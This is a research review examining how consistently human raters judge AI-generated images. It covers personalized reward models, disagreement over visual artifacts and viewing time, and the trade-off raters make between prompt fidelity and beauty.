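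This small lead is weak evidence of personal taste. The personalized model had trained on other people's PAMELA ratings, while HPSv3 had not, so the personalized model may have learned what PAMELA raters tend to like in general. Maerten and colleagues also tried different numbers of example images and similar raters on the test set, and 0.451 was the best result. With ten example images and five similar raters, the score was 0.388, below HPSv3's.

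The paper's own comparison of model versions raises further doubts. Across PAMELA and two older datasets, one of artworks and one of photographs, removing the numbers that represent each rater's taste increased the average rank correlation for new people from 0.498 to 0.532, so the blended estimates of new people's taste were making predictions worse.

The evidence for lasting personal taste is more convincing for people whose other ratings were in the training data. Adding the numbers the model had learned for each person raised the average rank correlation on new images from 0.508 to 0.556, and the share of correctly ordered pairs from 71.2% to 73.1%. Both versions of the model learned from the same data, so the gain is hard to explain without some stable private taste. But the gain is small, which suggests that most of what the model can predict is shared or comes from demographics.

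### Pairs that divide people

Maerten and colleagues also tested the personalized model on pairs of images where one person preferred A and another preferred B. A consensus reward model can be right about only one of the two people, so its accuracy on these pairs is 50%. The personalized model was right 61.4% of the time for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people.

The 61.4% is good evidence of private taste if a model that ignores who is rating would score 50% on the same pairs. It would score 50% if each person who preferred A were matched with one who preferred B. But if the test counts every rater, and five people preferred A while two preferred B, a model could always side with the majority and be right 71% of the time. Maerten and colleagues say the pairs have at least two conflicting preferences, but they don't say whether they balanced the two sides, and they report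 no score for a consensus model on these pairs.

They also checked the model's consistency by using it twice to improve images for the same people. Each time, a language model repeatedly rewrote a prompt to raise the predicted rating, and the two attempts produced similar results. For one person, both attempts changed the raw concrete walls in the original prompt to a weathered wall and added a mystical forest. This shows that the scoring model represents each person's preferences consistently, but not that the person would give the same ratings again.

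### Dropping near-ties

Many pairs in PAMELA are nearly tied. Raters use a continuous slider, so they rarely give two images the same rating, and the standard test counts even a tiny difference as a preference. When Maerten and colleagues removed pairs with small differences, the personalized model's accuracy rose to nearly 80% and its lead over HPSv3 grew slightly.

Maerten and colleagues conclude that many of the small differences are random. If choices within the removed pairs were completely random, those pairs would have to make up about 46% of all pairs to explain a rise from 66.3% to 80%.

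However, removing near-ties would make the test easier even if people answered with perfect consistency. A model that estimates each rating with some error is more likely to misorder two images when their true ratings are close. Someone might also have a slight but lasting preference for one image. Only a second round of ratings would show whether people reverse their small preferences more often than their large ones.

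Forced choices can exaggerate how much raters' tastes differ. A rater who finds two images equally good still has to pick one, and half the time that pick will differ from another undecided rater's. Letting raters mark a tie or say how strongly they prefer an image would help separate these cases from real differences in taste.

### Larger gains from personal weights

*Personalize at Test Time*, published in October 2026, reports a bigger benefit from knowing who is judging. Its method, PAT, scores each image on 50 visual dimensions, which the researchers derived from about 512 attributes such as art style, colour palette and mood. A person's score for an image is a weighted sum:

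score = sum over the 50 dimensions of (shared weight + personal adjustment) × image's value

PAT estimates each person's adjustments from their past choices and penalizes large adjustments, so the weights for someone with few recorded choices stay close to the shared weights. This matters because some people had only 11 to 20 choices from which to estimate 50 adjustments.

The researchers tested PAT on the 631 people with the most comparisons in Pick-a-Pic. They set aside 50 pairs from each person for testing and trained on the rest. PAT correctly predicted 77.1% of the choices in the test pairs, compared with 69.5% when everyone had the same weights. Personal weights improved accuracy by at least 5.5 percentage points whether people had many or few training pairs.

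Lasting taste may not explain the whole gain. Pick-a-Pic users write prompts and compare the resulting images, so someone may make several choices while working on one picture. *Personalize at Test Time* doesn't report whether it kept pairs from the same prompt or session together when dividing them into training and test sets. If it didn't, the model could learn from some pairs that a user wanted a dark, misty castle and then predict the user's other choices for that castle without learning anything about the user's lasting taste.

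People in Pick-a-Pic also judge different images, whereas PAMELA has many people rate the same ones. Suppose one person mostly asks for portraits and another for logos. Fine detail might matter in portraits and simplicity in logos, so the two would get different weights even if they had identical tastes. To rule this out, researchers could train on each person's earlier sessions, test on later ones with new prompts, and have other people judge the same images.

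Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems in *PALATE*, a study of retouched photographs. Professional retouchers made three versions of each portrait, and 25 volunteers ranked the versions of 1,000 portraits. Because the versions show the same person in the same pose, the volunteers mainly chose between styles, such as warmer or cooler skin tones. The researchers kept all comparisons from one volunteer's ranking of a portrait in the same part of the data, and tested on new people and new portraits.

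Wang and colleagues' personalized model predicted 72.8% of choices, compared with 58.1% for PickScore, a consensus reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic. But PickScore was not trained on retouched portraits, so much of the gap may be unrelated to personal taste. They also write that the volunteers ranked the portraits "under five aesthetic styles". If this means the volunteers followed a style assigned to them, the model may have learned the assignments rather than anyone's own taste.

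### Do groups prefer different styles?

The evidence suggests that building one reward model for each age group or culture, instead of one for each person, would capture only a small part of private taste. In Hönekopp's experiment with Asian, Black and white raters, people rated faces of their own race at 3.5 on average, while raters of other races gave the same faces 3.3. An individual's private liking or dislike for a face was typically about 0.8 points, roughly four times that 0.2-point gap.

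Maerten and colleagues also found that adding demographic details improved predictions only slightly, raising the average rank correlation for new people from 0.490 to 0.498. Groups could still differ more strongly over particular styles, since a preference that matters for only a few images may barely affect an average over all of them.

Maerten and colleagues claim that younger people prefer more saturated images. To test this, they averaged the model's learned numbers for people in each age group and had a language model rewrite prompts to raise that group's predicted rating. Images made for younger groups had more saturated colours, but no younger or older people rated those images in this test. The procedure generated 20 new prompts in each of up to five rounds and kept the best, which could turn a very small difference in the model into an obvious difference in the pictures. A more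 direct check would compare how younger and older people rated the saturated and muted images already in PAMELA.

Maerten and colleagues also conclude that consensus reward models favour saturation because they reflect the tastes of dominant groups of raters. That is possible, but showing it would require knowing who those raters were and what they liked. Chamberlain's review reports that Western observers generally prefer relatively saturated colours, so a reward model could instead learn to favour saturation from a widely shared taste. However, people who like saturated colours may not like whole pictures filled with them.

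Chamberlain describes cultural differences in colour and composition preferences. One theory is that people like colours they associate with things they like, such as blue with clear skies. The associations that matter seem to vary by country. Objects, such as red apples, mattered more for Americans, while symbols, such as red for revolution, mattered more for Chinese participants. Among the Himba people of Namibia, such associations did not predict colour preferences at all. Where people prefer an object to sit in a frame also depends on the direction in which they read. A reward model trained on ratings from one country could therefore favour compositions that look slightly wrong to people elsewhere.

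Upbringing may affect how typical a person's taste is. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* examined how typical each person's preferences were. For abstract images, differences in typicality appeared to come entirely from the environment, including the environment that family members share. This finding doesn't identify which styles people from different backgrounds prefer.

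**Art training.** *Warm, lively, rough?* compared art history students with psychology students who knew much less about art. It calculated the beholder index for each group but treated the comparison as purely descriptive because it had no suitable significance test. Training could make people agree more by teaching them common standards, or less by helping them develop their own. This matters for HPSv3 because Ma and colleagues selected its raters for agreement with professional artists.

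Maerten and colleagues argue that people systematically prefer photorealistic images to the stylized "AI look". For a prompt asking for giant mossy rocks floating above the clouds, "inspired by surrealist art", their personalized model steered the image towards realistic textures and lighting, while the consensus reward models made it more surreal. This is evidence about the model's predictions. In a separate study, people did prefer images optimized with the personalized model to the originals, but those images also differed in composition and lighting, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of photorealism. An average preference for realism would also be a poor guide to what someone wants when they ask for surrealist art.

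**Deliberately unattractive images.** People can like pictures that aren't pleasant. To choose their abstract paintings, Leder and colleagues had 27 people rate 125 candidates separately for liking and for valence, meaning how positive or negative they seemed. Enough paintings combined high liking with low valence to make up a quarter of the final set. PAMELA's slider would obscure such cases because it combines beauty and liking in a single rating. Someone who loves a grotesque monster because it is ugly has no obvious place to put the slider, and two people with the same taste could rate it very differently.

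## Do raters agree on which visual errors matter?

Raters agree closely about misspelled words but much less about how serious a picture's visual errors (artifacts) are, even though an error like a six-fingered hand is not a matter of taste. They also miss many errors unless they look for several seconds.

### Noticing, classifying and minding

Suppose two raters look at a portrait of someone with six fingers on one hand, and only one marks it down. The other may not have noticed the extra finger, or may have noticed it but not considered it an error, perhaps because the picture is surreal. They may also have considered it an error but not minded it.

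The remedy depends on why raters disagree. If a rater missed the finger, someone can point it out. If the raters disagree about what counts as an error, a clearer definition may help. Neither remedy changes how much an error bothers a rater, which is closer to personal taste.

Developers usually try to settle what counts as an error through the instructions they give raters. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) told raters to mark distorted, missing or additional body parts "unless specified in the text caption". This works if the prompt specifies six fingers, but "a surreal portrait" calls for something strange without specifying what, so raters still have to guess.

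Rating instructions can also count a breach of custom as an error. The guidelines that Xu and colleagues gave their raters list a person eating noodles by hand as a mistake, alongside a Spider-Man with more than two legs. They also describe repeated objects as a less serious fault but allow little tolerance for errors in human bodies. Raters who follow these rules will agree more often, but some of that agreement comes from the developer's priorities.

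### Checkboxes, scores and marked regions

The simplest way to record errors is with checkboxes. Xu and colleagues had raters tick any of seven problems they saw in an image, including abnormal bodies, obvious repetition and blur. Only one person annotated each prompt, so nobody knows whether a second rater would have ticked the same boxes.

A severity score gives more information about an error, but it combines whether the rater noticed the error with how much it bothered them. On the seven-point fidelity scale that Xu and colleagues used, 1 means an obvious error that seriously spoils the picture, 4 means an obvious but harmless mistake, such as a tyre separated from its car, and 7 means a beautiful picture with no errors. Two raters who both see the loose tyre can give different scores because only one of them thinks it spoils the picture.

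In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked raters to score "detail quality" from 1 to 5. This covers distorted hands and faces but also the delicacy of texture, hair and light, so scores may partly reflect taste. Three people rated each pair of images, and the researchers averaged their answers. They had already disqualified people whose trial answers differed too much from the majority's. The averages therefore show little about how much people disagree about errors.

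Liang and colleagues had 27 trained raters mark where the errors were in about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, with three raters per image. Raters clicked on each error, and each click covered a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height. They also scored each image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

The researchers averaged the three raters' scores and combined their clicks into a single heatmap. A spot that all three raters marked has a value of 1, and a spot that only one marked has a value of one-third. However, the heatmap doesn't show why the other two raters left a spot unmarked. They may have missed a subtle error, or the third rater may have mistaken a deliberate oddity for an error.

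All three raters gave the same score about 25% of the time and were within one point of each other about 85% of the time. The second figure overstates how much they agree, because scores on a five-point scale are often close together by chance. For example, three raters who gave scores from 1 to 5 at random in the proportions 5%, 20%, 35%, 30% and 10% would be within one point of each other 44% of the time.

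Liang and colleagues also found that raters marked faces and hands more than necessary, so they gave the raters frequent feedback to make them less "nitpicking". This feedback may have made the data more consistent, but it also taught raters which errors to ignore.

### Agreement depends on the question

In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) had the same six people, all with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, record artifacts in two ways. The raters judged images that three recent generators had made from 30 prompts likely to cause errors.

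When the raters scored each image from 1 to 5 for realism and absence of artifacts, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.39. The highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart for 62.2% of images. Liang and colleagues found a gap that large for about 15% of images, but they had three raters per image instead of six, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusual opinion.

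The raters then brushed over the regions they considered artifacts, and the researchers calculated the share of the image each had marked. Alpha rose to 0.82, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.89. Eldesokey and colleagues conclude that brushing is more reliable because artifacts occur in particular places.

But brushing also changes what the ratings measure, from how bad the errors are to how much of the picture they cover. A rater who finds a malformed hand unbearable and one who barely minds it would brush over the same hand. Two raters could also mark different parts of the picture and count as agreeing, provided the areas were the same size. The higher alpha therefore doesn't show that the raters agreed more about which errors matter.

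The share of images with extreme disagreement also fell, from 62.2% to zero. However, the researchers defined extreme disagreement as a gap of at least 40% of the scoring range. If that range runs from none of the image to all of it, the areas two raters mark would have to differ by at least 40% of the whole image, which is unlikely when most artifacts are small.

Misspelled text best supports the claim that artifacts are objective. When Eldesokey and colleagues asked raters whether all the text in an image was correct, agreement (alpha) was 0.63. It was 0.96 when raters judged each expected word separately and marked any extra words in the gaps. Raters can check the text against the prompt, and they don't have to decide how much a spelling mistake matters.

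Agreement on severity (alpha 0.39) is not much higher than agreement beyond chance on overall preferences in Xu and colleagues' data (0.31). The comparison is rough, because raters in one study scored single images and those in the other ranked images from the same prompt. Still, it offers little evidence that people agree much more about how bad the errors are than about which picture they like.

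### Checking errors that someone else has found

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, made it easier to separate noticing an error from classifying it. Three annotators examined each image in turn. Each saw the regions already marked and added any that earlier annotators had missed. The researchers kept all the marks, including conflicting ones. For a sample of images, three other people then judged whether each marked region was a clear artifact, an ambiguous one or not an artifact.

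These last three people were shown where to look, so they were unlikely to disagree just because one of them had missed an error. Xiao and colleagues report that confidence was generally high and that a small proportion of cases were controversial. They don't give an agreement statistic, and average confidence could be high partly because many of the marked errors were obvious.

They also excluded images in unrealistic styles, and Liang and colleagues chose mostly photorealistic images. Raters probably agree less about errors in paintings or surreal art, where a strange shape could be deliberate.

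Even in realistic pictures, style and error can overlap. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) counts waxy skin and a cinematic look as "stylistic artifacts", but someone making a film poster might want the cinematic look.

Different definitions also make it hard to know whether an automatic artifact detector works in general, because a detector could do well on one dataset by learning how that dataset's creators define an error. *ArtifactLens* (2026) tests detection on five existing datasets of errors in generated people and reports that no earlier work had used more than one.

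### Have artifacts become rare?

Artifacts were very common in 2023. Xu and colleagues' raters reported body problems in 21.14% of images on average across prompt categories, and obvious repetition in 3.16%. Liang and colleagues found that only about 10% of Pick-a-Pic images were free of artifacts and implausible content. Their figure covers every kind of error, including distorted objects and nonsensical text, so it doesn't contradict the 21.14% for body problems.

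Newer generators do much better on at least one measure, the artifact score. Eldesokey and colleagues tested four of them, including Google's Nano Banana and FLUX.2-dev, on 43 prompts, and the scores ranged from 0.995 to 0.998 out of 1. The researchers conclude that recent systems have largely solved the problem of low-level artifacts.

If the score is the share of the image that raters left unmarked, they marked only 0.2% to 0.5% of it. But an area that small can contain an important error. In an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, 0.3% is a square about 56 pixels wide, which could hold a malformed hand in a full-length portrait. Eldesokey and colleagues also acknowledge that brushing doesn't fully capture missing objects or parts, since a rater can't easily mark a missing finger.

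These scores can't be compared directly with the 21.14% from 2023, which counts images rather than area. The number of errors people find also depends on how thoroughly they search. Xiao and colleagues had three people search each image in turn and collected 18,202 marked artifacts, or five to six per image. Their generators ranged from older systems such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 to FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

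Training on a reward can also bring artifacts back, as it did in experiments by Hong and colleagues, so an error rate that was low before the training may not stay low.

### What people miss at a glance

The best evidence on viewing time comes from Kamali and colleagues, who asked more than 50,000 visitors to a public website whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. The main experiment used 149 photographs and 450 generated images that the researchers chose because they were not obviously artificial at first glance. After a visitor's first five images, the website randomly assigned each image a viewing time of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no time limit.

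People correctly identified generated images 72% of the time after viewing them for one second, 77% after five and 82% after 20. For 43% of the generated images, fewer than half of viewers recognized the image as artificial after one second. After 20 seconds, that fell to 17% of the images. The share of viewers who recognized one picture as artificial rose from 27% after one second to 70% after 20.

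Extra viewing time helped most with functional errors, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. When viewing time increased from one second to unlimited, accuracy improved by 18% for images with these errors and by 11% for images with anatomical or stylistic ones. When people explained their answers, about 21% of their comments mentioned functional errors and 61% mentioned anatomical ones, although the researchers found functional errors in more of the images they examined. This comparison is approximate because a language model sorted the comments and the researchers examined only the harder images.

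However, a person can recognize an AI-generated image without noticing an error, either from the picture's general look or by guessing correctly for the wrong reason. People also mistook real photographs for generated images, and their accuracy on photographs stopped improving after about five seconds. Some may have been seeing errors that weren't there.

Image size probably has a similar effect to viewing time, since a malformed finger may be only a few pixels wide on a phone. Kamali and colleagues varied the time but not the size, so their results don't measure this effect. Showing raters the same images as thumbnails and at full size would test it directly.

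Technical training doesn't seem to be enough to make raters agree about severity, since the six raters with an alpha of 0.39 were all specialists. Knowing what something should look like may matter more. When Eldesokey and colleagues asked the same raters about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products, they answered "unsure" 63% of the time. This fell to 2.5% when they saw three reference images beside the generated one. But alpha rose only from 0.47 to 0.57, so the raters still often disagreed when they knew what to compare the image with.

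### When most raters miss an error

If raters notice small errors only on close inspection, viewing time can change which image wins. Suppose image A has no errors, while image B is more attractive but has a subtle one. Of the raters who miss the error, 70% choose B. Those who notice it all choose A. If a fraction q of raters notice the error, then:

share choosing B = 0.7 × (1 − q)

B wins with 63% of the votes when 10% of raters notice the error, but gets only 35% when half of them notice it. B loses its majority once q, the share of raters who notice the error, passes 2/7, or about 29%. This happens without any change in the raters' tastes or any disagreement about whether the error is bad.

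Closer inspection can also make raters agree less at first. Two raters would choose the same image 58% of the time if nobody noticed the error, but 50% of the time if 29% of raters noticed it. Agreement would then rise as more raters noticed, reaching 100% if everyone did. A low agreement rate could therefore mean that some raters had looked more carefully than others.

More raters wouldn't solve this problem if they all looked just as briefly. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to favour images like B, and people who checked the results quickly would approve of them. Both the proxy reward and the supposed gold-standard ratings could then rise while small errors accumulated.

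How long raters should look depends partly on what the image is for. An error that nobody notices in a social media feed may not matter there, but it could matter a great deal on a printed poster or in an anatomy textbook. Researchers could test whether pointing out errors changes raters' choices by asking them to choose an image, showing them the marked errors, and asking them to choose again. They could also ask whether each rater had already seen the error and whether they agreed it was an error. A rater who had seen it, agreed it was an error and still chose the same image would not mind it enough to change their choice.

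## How do raters weigh a faithful image against a beautiful one?

Two raters can agree that one image matches the prompt better and another looks better, yet choose different images because they disagree about which quality matters more. Developers often settle this in the instructions they give raters, so the gold standard depends partly on who wrote the instructions.

### Agreeing on the parts but not the whole

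Suppose raters score each image from 0 to 1 for prompt fidelity and for beauty, then combine the two:

overall score = w × prompt fidelity + (1 − w) × beauty

Here w is the weight a rater gives to prompt fidelity. For example, two images are generated from a prompt for two boats on a river. Image A shows both boats in dull light and scores 0.9 for fidelity and 0.5 for beauty. Image B shows only one boat, at sunset, and scores 0.6 for fidelity and 0.9 for beauty.

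Every rater accepts all four numbers. A rater with a w of 0.5 gives A an overall score of 0.70 and B 0.75, so they choose B. A rater with a w of 0.65 gives A 0.76 and B about 0.71, so they choose A.

A leads by 0.3 on prompt fidelity and B leads by 0.4 on beauty, so A wins if 0.3w is more than 0.4(1 − w). That happens when w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. For any pair where one image is more faithful and the other more beautiful, the break-even weight is:

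break-even w = beauty lead / (beauty lead + prompt fidelity lead)

If raters' weights are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, 57% will choose A and 43% will choose B. Two random raters would then agree only 51% of the time, even though they see both images the same way. If one image were better on both counts, they would always agree. A study's agreement rate therefore depends partly on how often its image pairs force a choice between beauty and faithfulness to the prompt.

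Raters may not add up separate scores for faithfulness and beauty. Some may reject any image that leaves out a boat the prompt asked for, however beautiful the sunset, and others may check the prompt only to break a tie.

### Instructions that set the weight

Xu and colleagues told their raters to consider image-text alignment, fidelity and harmlessness. They use "fidelity" to mean that objects have the right shape and features, such as a unicorn having only one horn. Their term for prompt fidelity is "alignment." A perfectly drawn cat would score high on their "fidelity" even if the prompt asked for a dog.

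For most tasks, raters had to put fidelity and harmlessness above alignment. The exception was an image that clearly matched the text better and was only slightly worse in the other respects, as long as its faults weren't in a sensitive area such as the human body. Raters had to decide what counted as "clearly" and "slightly", and the instructions encouraged them to use their best judgement.

Wu and colleagues gave beauty a higher priority. Raters had to rank the more attractive and better-made image first, even if the other matched the prompt better. They were to compare how well the images matched the prompt only when the images were about equally appealing. In one example, for a prompt asking for a cat with two horns, Wu and colleagues ranked an image with elf ears instead of horns above one that was blurry and badly deformed.

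Raters who followed these rules would choose image B in the boat example, however they personally weighed faithfulness against beauty. Under the rules of Xu and colleagues, the choice would depend on why B looked better. If the boats in A were malformed, B would usually win. If both images were well drawn and B had a nicer sky, A would probably win, because beauty was not one of the three main criteria. Two teams could therefore give the same pair opposite labels without any rater making a mistake, and a reward model trained on one team's labels would learn that team's rule along with its raters' preferences.

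Other teams left the weighting to the raters. For the Multi-dimensional Human Preference (MHP) dataset, Zhang and colleagues collected separate scores for aesthetics, detail quality and semantic alignment, their term for prompt fidelity. Raters also gave an overall score based on the other three and their "subjective preferences", with no stated weights.

Zhang and colleagues then averaged the scores of the three raters who judged each pair. If two raters had a w of 0.5 and the third had a w of 0.65, B would win on average, and the result would not show that the third rater preferred A. Inspectors also checked 20% of the annotations, and any that differed significantly from their own were redone. Inspectors could therefore have treated an unusual weighting as an error.

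Ma and colleagues say their HPDv3 guidelines cover three dimensions, but they list only two, prompt alignment and aesthetic quality. They give no rule for cases where the two conflict. Their raters may still have weighed the two similarly, because applicants had to match the choices of professional artists to be hired.

Speed could affect how raters weigh faithfulness against beauty, as well as which errors they notice. In one example that Ma and colleagues published, 19 raters took an average of 5.7 seconds to judge a pair, and the fastest took less than a second. That leaves little time to check an image against a long prompt, so hurried raters may judge more by beauty.

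### When the prompt asks for an ugly or plain image

Beauty and prompt fidelity conflict most directly when someone wants an unattractive picture. If a prompt asks for a dingy motel room, a dingy image might score 0.9 for fidelity and 0.2 for beauty, while a bright, tidy room scores 0.5 and 0.8. A rater would have to give fidelity more than 60% of the weight to prefer the dingy image, so a rater who cares equally about both would choose the tidy room.

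Rating instructions can make this worse. Xu and colleagues' instructions counted images that cause psychological discomfort as harmful, and usually ranked harmlessness above alignment with the prompt. A frightening horror image could therefore lose to one that wasn't frightening.

The paper mentions the prompt "monster peering out of a cave, dark lighting, horror, realistic" when discussing toxic and violent content. It treats generators' inability to recognize and avoid such problems in a prompt as a weakness, but the person who wrote this prompt probably wanted a disturbing picture. The instructions allowed nudity when the prompt called for artistic work, but made no similar exception for fear or disgust.

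Raters could also skip tasks involving gore or horror if they felt uncomfortable. This is a reasonable protection, but it means the judgements of horror images come mostly from people who mind such images less.

Wu and colleagues' rules would cause similar problems for someone who wanted a blurry, amateurish photo, because severe blur was a reason to rank an image lower even if it matched the prompt better.

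Some raters may avoid the conflict by judging how well an image is made rather than how pleasant it is. Ma and colleagues define aesthetic quality as both visual appeal and technical execution, so their guidelines allow either approach. With this definition, as with PAMELA's combined rating of beauty and liking, raters have no clear way to score a well-painted image of a hideous monster.

Requests for plain images raise the same issue to a lesser degree. Someone who needs a simple diagram or a passport photo may not want dramatic lighting and rich detail, even if most raters find them attractive. To test how often raters prefer such additions, researchers could collect requests for plain and ugly images and ask people to choose between images, both with the prompt shown and with it hidden.

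### What weights do people actually use?

One way to estimate how much each quality of an image matters to people is to have them judge the same images overall and on each quality separately. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, had more than 40 AI researchers each compare about 30 pairs of images. The raters chose the better image overall and on six attributes: aesthetics, style, artifacts, anatomy, composition (whether things were in the right place and number) and object adherence (whether the image contained the objects in the prompt).

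Overall preference correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that object adherence may be relatively unimportant to people.

This doesn't show that people care little about the prompt. Composition, which is also part of prompt fidelity, correlated strongly with overall preference. Object adherence may also have been similar for both images in most pairs. If a prompt asks for a tiger by some flowers and both images show that, object adherence can't explain which one a rater prefers, even if the rater would reject an image with no tiger.

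The weighting formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a rater gives equal weight to prompt fidelity and beauty, and the two vary independently. If the standard deviation of beauty across the images is three times that of prompt fidelity, the overall score will correlate at 0.95 with beauty and only 0.32 with prompt fidelity. Someone who read these correlations as weights would wrongly conclude that the rater cared mostly about beauty.

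The study also can't show whether raters weighed aesthetics differently, because only one person judged each pair. A strong correlation across the group could arise if everyone weighs aesthetics heavily or if only some people do. The team compared some of the ratings with those of college students. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 depending on the attribute, so the AI researchers' ratings were not extremely unusual.

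Parthasarathy and colleagues repeated the analysis with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the raters. Both models matched the human raters best on object adherence. But object adherence correlated highly with the overall score in Claude's ratings, and not in people's. An automated judge can therefore be relatively good at assessing one aspect of an image and still combine the aspects differently from people. Newer models may behave differently.

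Another clue is which simple score better predicts people's choices. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, measures how well an image matches its prompt. The aesthetic score measures visual appeal regardless of the prompt. The first three rows of the table come from tests by Zhang and colleagues, and the last comes from *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PickScore.

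| Who collected the choices | Rule for conflicts | CLIP accuracy | Aesthetic score accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Image quality and harmlessness usually come first | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | Beauty and image quality come first | 71.2% | 72.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| Kirstain and colleagues | None; prompt authors chose | 60.8% | 56.8% |

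The aesthetic score did better than CLIP in the two datasets whose instructions favoured image quality, and CLIP did better in the two without such instructions. This is consistent with the instructions changing how raters weighed faithfulness against beauty. However, some of the differences are small, and the datasets also had different prompts, images and raters. Kirstain and colleagues used their own version of CLIP and gave partial credit for ties, so random guessing would score 56.8% in their test. Prompt writers may also have wanted things they didn't write down.

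Xu and colleagues found that a weighted combination of CLIP and the aesthetic score predicted their raters' choices better than either score alone, but much less well than ImageReward.

Kirstain and colleagues got a similar result when they used different scores to select images. They generated several images for each prompt, sometimes adding phrases such as "breathtaking" and "award-winning" to the prompt. People then compared the images each score ranked highest. PickScore's selections had a win rate of 71.3% against CLIP's and 85.1% against the aesthetic score's. People seem to have wanted more than beauty, although the aesthetic score may be a poor measure of what they find beautiful. And adding "breathtaking" would be a mistake if the prompt's author wanted a plain picture.

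Kirstain and colleagues noticed that when PickScore and CLIP ranked images differently, PickScore often gave the more attractive image the higher score, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt". PickScore was trained on people's choices, so its scores may reflect a real willingness to accept a less faithful image if it looks better. Beauty may also have been easier for the model to learn than the details of a prompt. The observation comes from looking at examples and doesn't show how often this happens.

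### Do raters agree more when they judge only the prompt?

If different weights cause much of the disagreement, raters should agree more when they have only one thing to judge. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) gave raters such a task in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*. Each pair of images contained an unusual one that matched the prompt and a more typical one that got a detail wrong. For example, one prompt described an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image showed a cockroach and one branch, and the other showed a cat but got the branch wrong.

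Six raters judged 900 pairs of images of animals, objects and people. Roy and colleagues told them to judge only how well each image matched the prompt and not to favour an image because it was more common, realistic or attractive. They could also call a tie.

The majority chose the correct image in 91% of the animal pairs, 86% of the pairs showing people and 82% of the object pairs. The average kappa between two raters was 0.68, much higher than the 0.31 for overall preferences in Xu and colleagues' data and somewhat higher than the 0.39 to 0.60 that Wiles and colleagues found for prompt fidelity.

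But the higher agreement may have little to do with the question. The researchers designed each pair to differ in one visible detail, such as the number of branches or the position of a rock, and used two AI models to filter out images that didn't match their descriptions. Ordinary pairs of generated images rarely differ so clearly. The kappa was also weighted, which can make some disagreements count less than others.

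Roy and colleagues didn't ask the same raters which image they preferred overall, so the study can't show whether agreement would have been lower on that question. Zhang and colleagues' data would allow a better test, because three people gave the same images both an alignment score and an overall score. With the individual scores, researchers could compare how often raters agreed on each type of score.

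Even with a single criterion, some raters interpreted the task differently. Kappa was 0.87 for the pairs of raters who agreed most and 0.41 for the pair who agreed least. In 9% to 18% of image pairs, depending on the category, the majority didn't choose the image that was supposed to be correct. Raters may have missed a detail or favoured the familiar image despite the instructions. Some of the supposedly correct images may also have been wrong, since a person who checked the filtering decisions on a separate set of images disagreed with 14% of them.

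Automatic scores did much worse than people. PickScore ranked the correct image higher in 31% to 34% of pairs, and HPS v2, the reward model of Wu and colleagues, in 25% to 38%. Choosing at random would give 50%. Training on overall preferences may lead reward models to give too little weight to the prompt, but that cannot be the whole cause, because CLIP did about as badly, at 25% to 32%, without being trained on people's preferences between generated images. Another cause may be a tendency to give familiar subjects higher scores.

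Roy and colleagues also trained a scorer for this task. It ranked the correct image higher in 98% of the object pairs, while the majority of human raters chose that image in only 82%. The scorer was therefore more accurate than the raters if the prompt's literal meaning is the gold truth, but at least some of its apparent successes count as errors if the majority's choice is used instead.

### Would separate scores remove the conflict?

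Raters could score prompt fidelity and beauty separately instead of choosing the better image overall, and nobody would have to combine the two scores. In the boat example, the raters would agree that A was more faithful and B more beautiful, so their disagreement would disappear.

With separate scores, a developer can tell whether two raters disagree about what is in an image or about how much each quality matters, and can change the weights later without collecting new ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that gives an image separate scores for aesthetics, detail, alignment and overall quality.

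Raters may find it hard to score the components separately, however. Someone who loves an image may score its match to the prompt more generously, especially when giving every score in one sitting. Poor quality can also make it unclear what an image shows. Xu and colleagues suggest that very bad images may affect whether raters think an object matches the text. For example, a shapeless brown animal is ugly, but raters may also not count it as the dog the prompt requested.

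Even with perfectly separate scores for fidelity and beauty, a developer still has to choose how to weigh them, and raters disagree about that. A developer who keeps the best of 64 images has to combine the scores to rank all 64, and one who fine-tunes a generator on both scores has to decide how much beauty is worth a loss of prompt fidelity. The training would favour images like B with a w of 0.5 and images like A with a w of 0.65.

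The developer could avoid weights by setting a minimum score for prompt fidelity instead. If the minimum is 0.8, B fails and A wins. If it is 0.5, both images pass and B wins on beauty. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and the right choice may differ between an advertisement and a textbook illustration. Raters could vote on each choice, but with three or more components, majority preferences can be circular, with most raters preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

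Researchers who only want to describe a generator can report the scores side by side. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of generative models, gives an HPSv3 score, which depends on the prompt, and an aesthetic score, which doesn't. It also reports that its image generator ranked fourth in a public vote in May 2026, and first among open-weight models. Readers can decide how much each result matters. But the public vote combines everything into one preference, and nobody recorded how much weight each voter gave to faithfulness or beauty.

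## Do people who wrote the prompt judge differently from third-party raters?

Third-party raters often choose a different image from the person who wrote the prompt, but they disagree with each other about as often. No study seems to have shown how much of the difference comes from having written the prompt.

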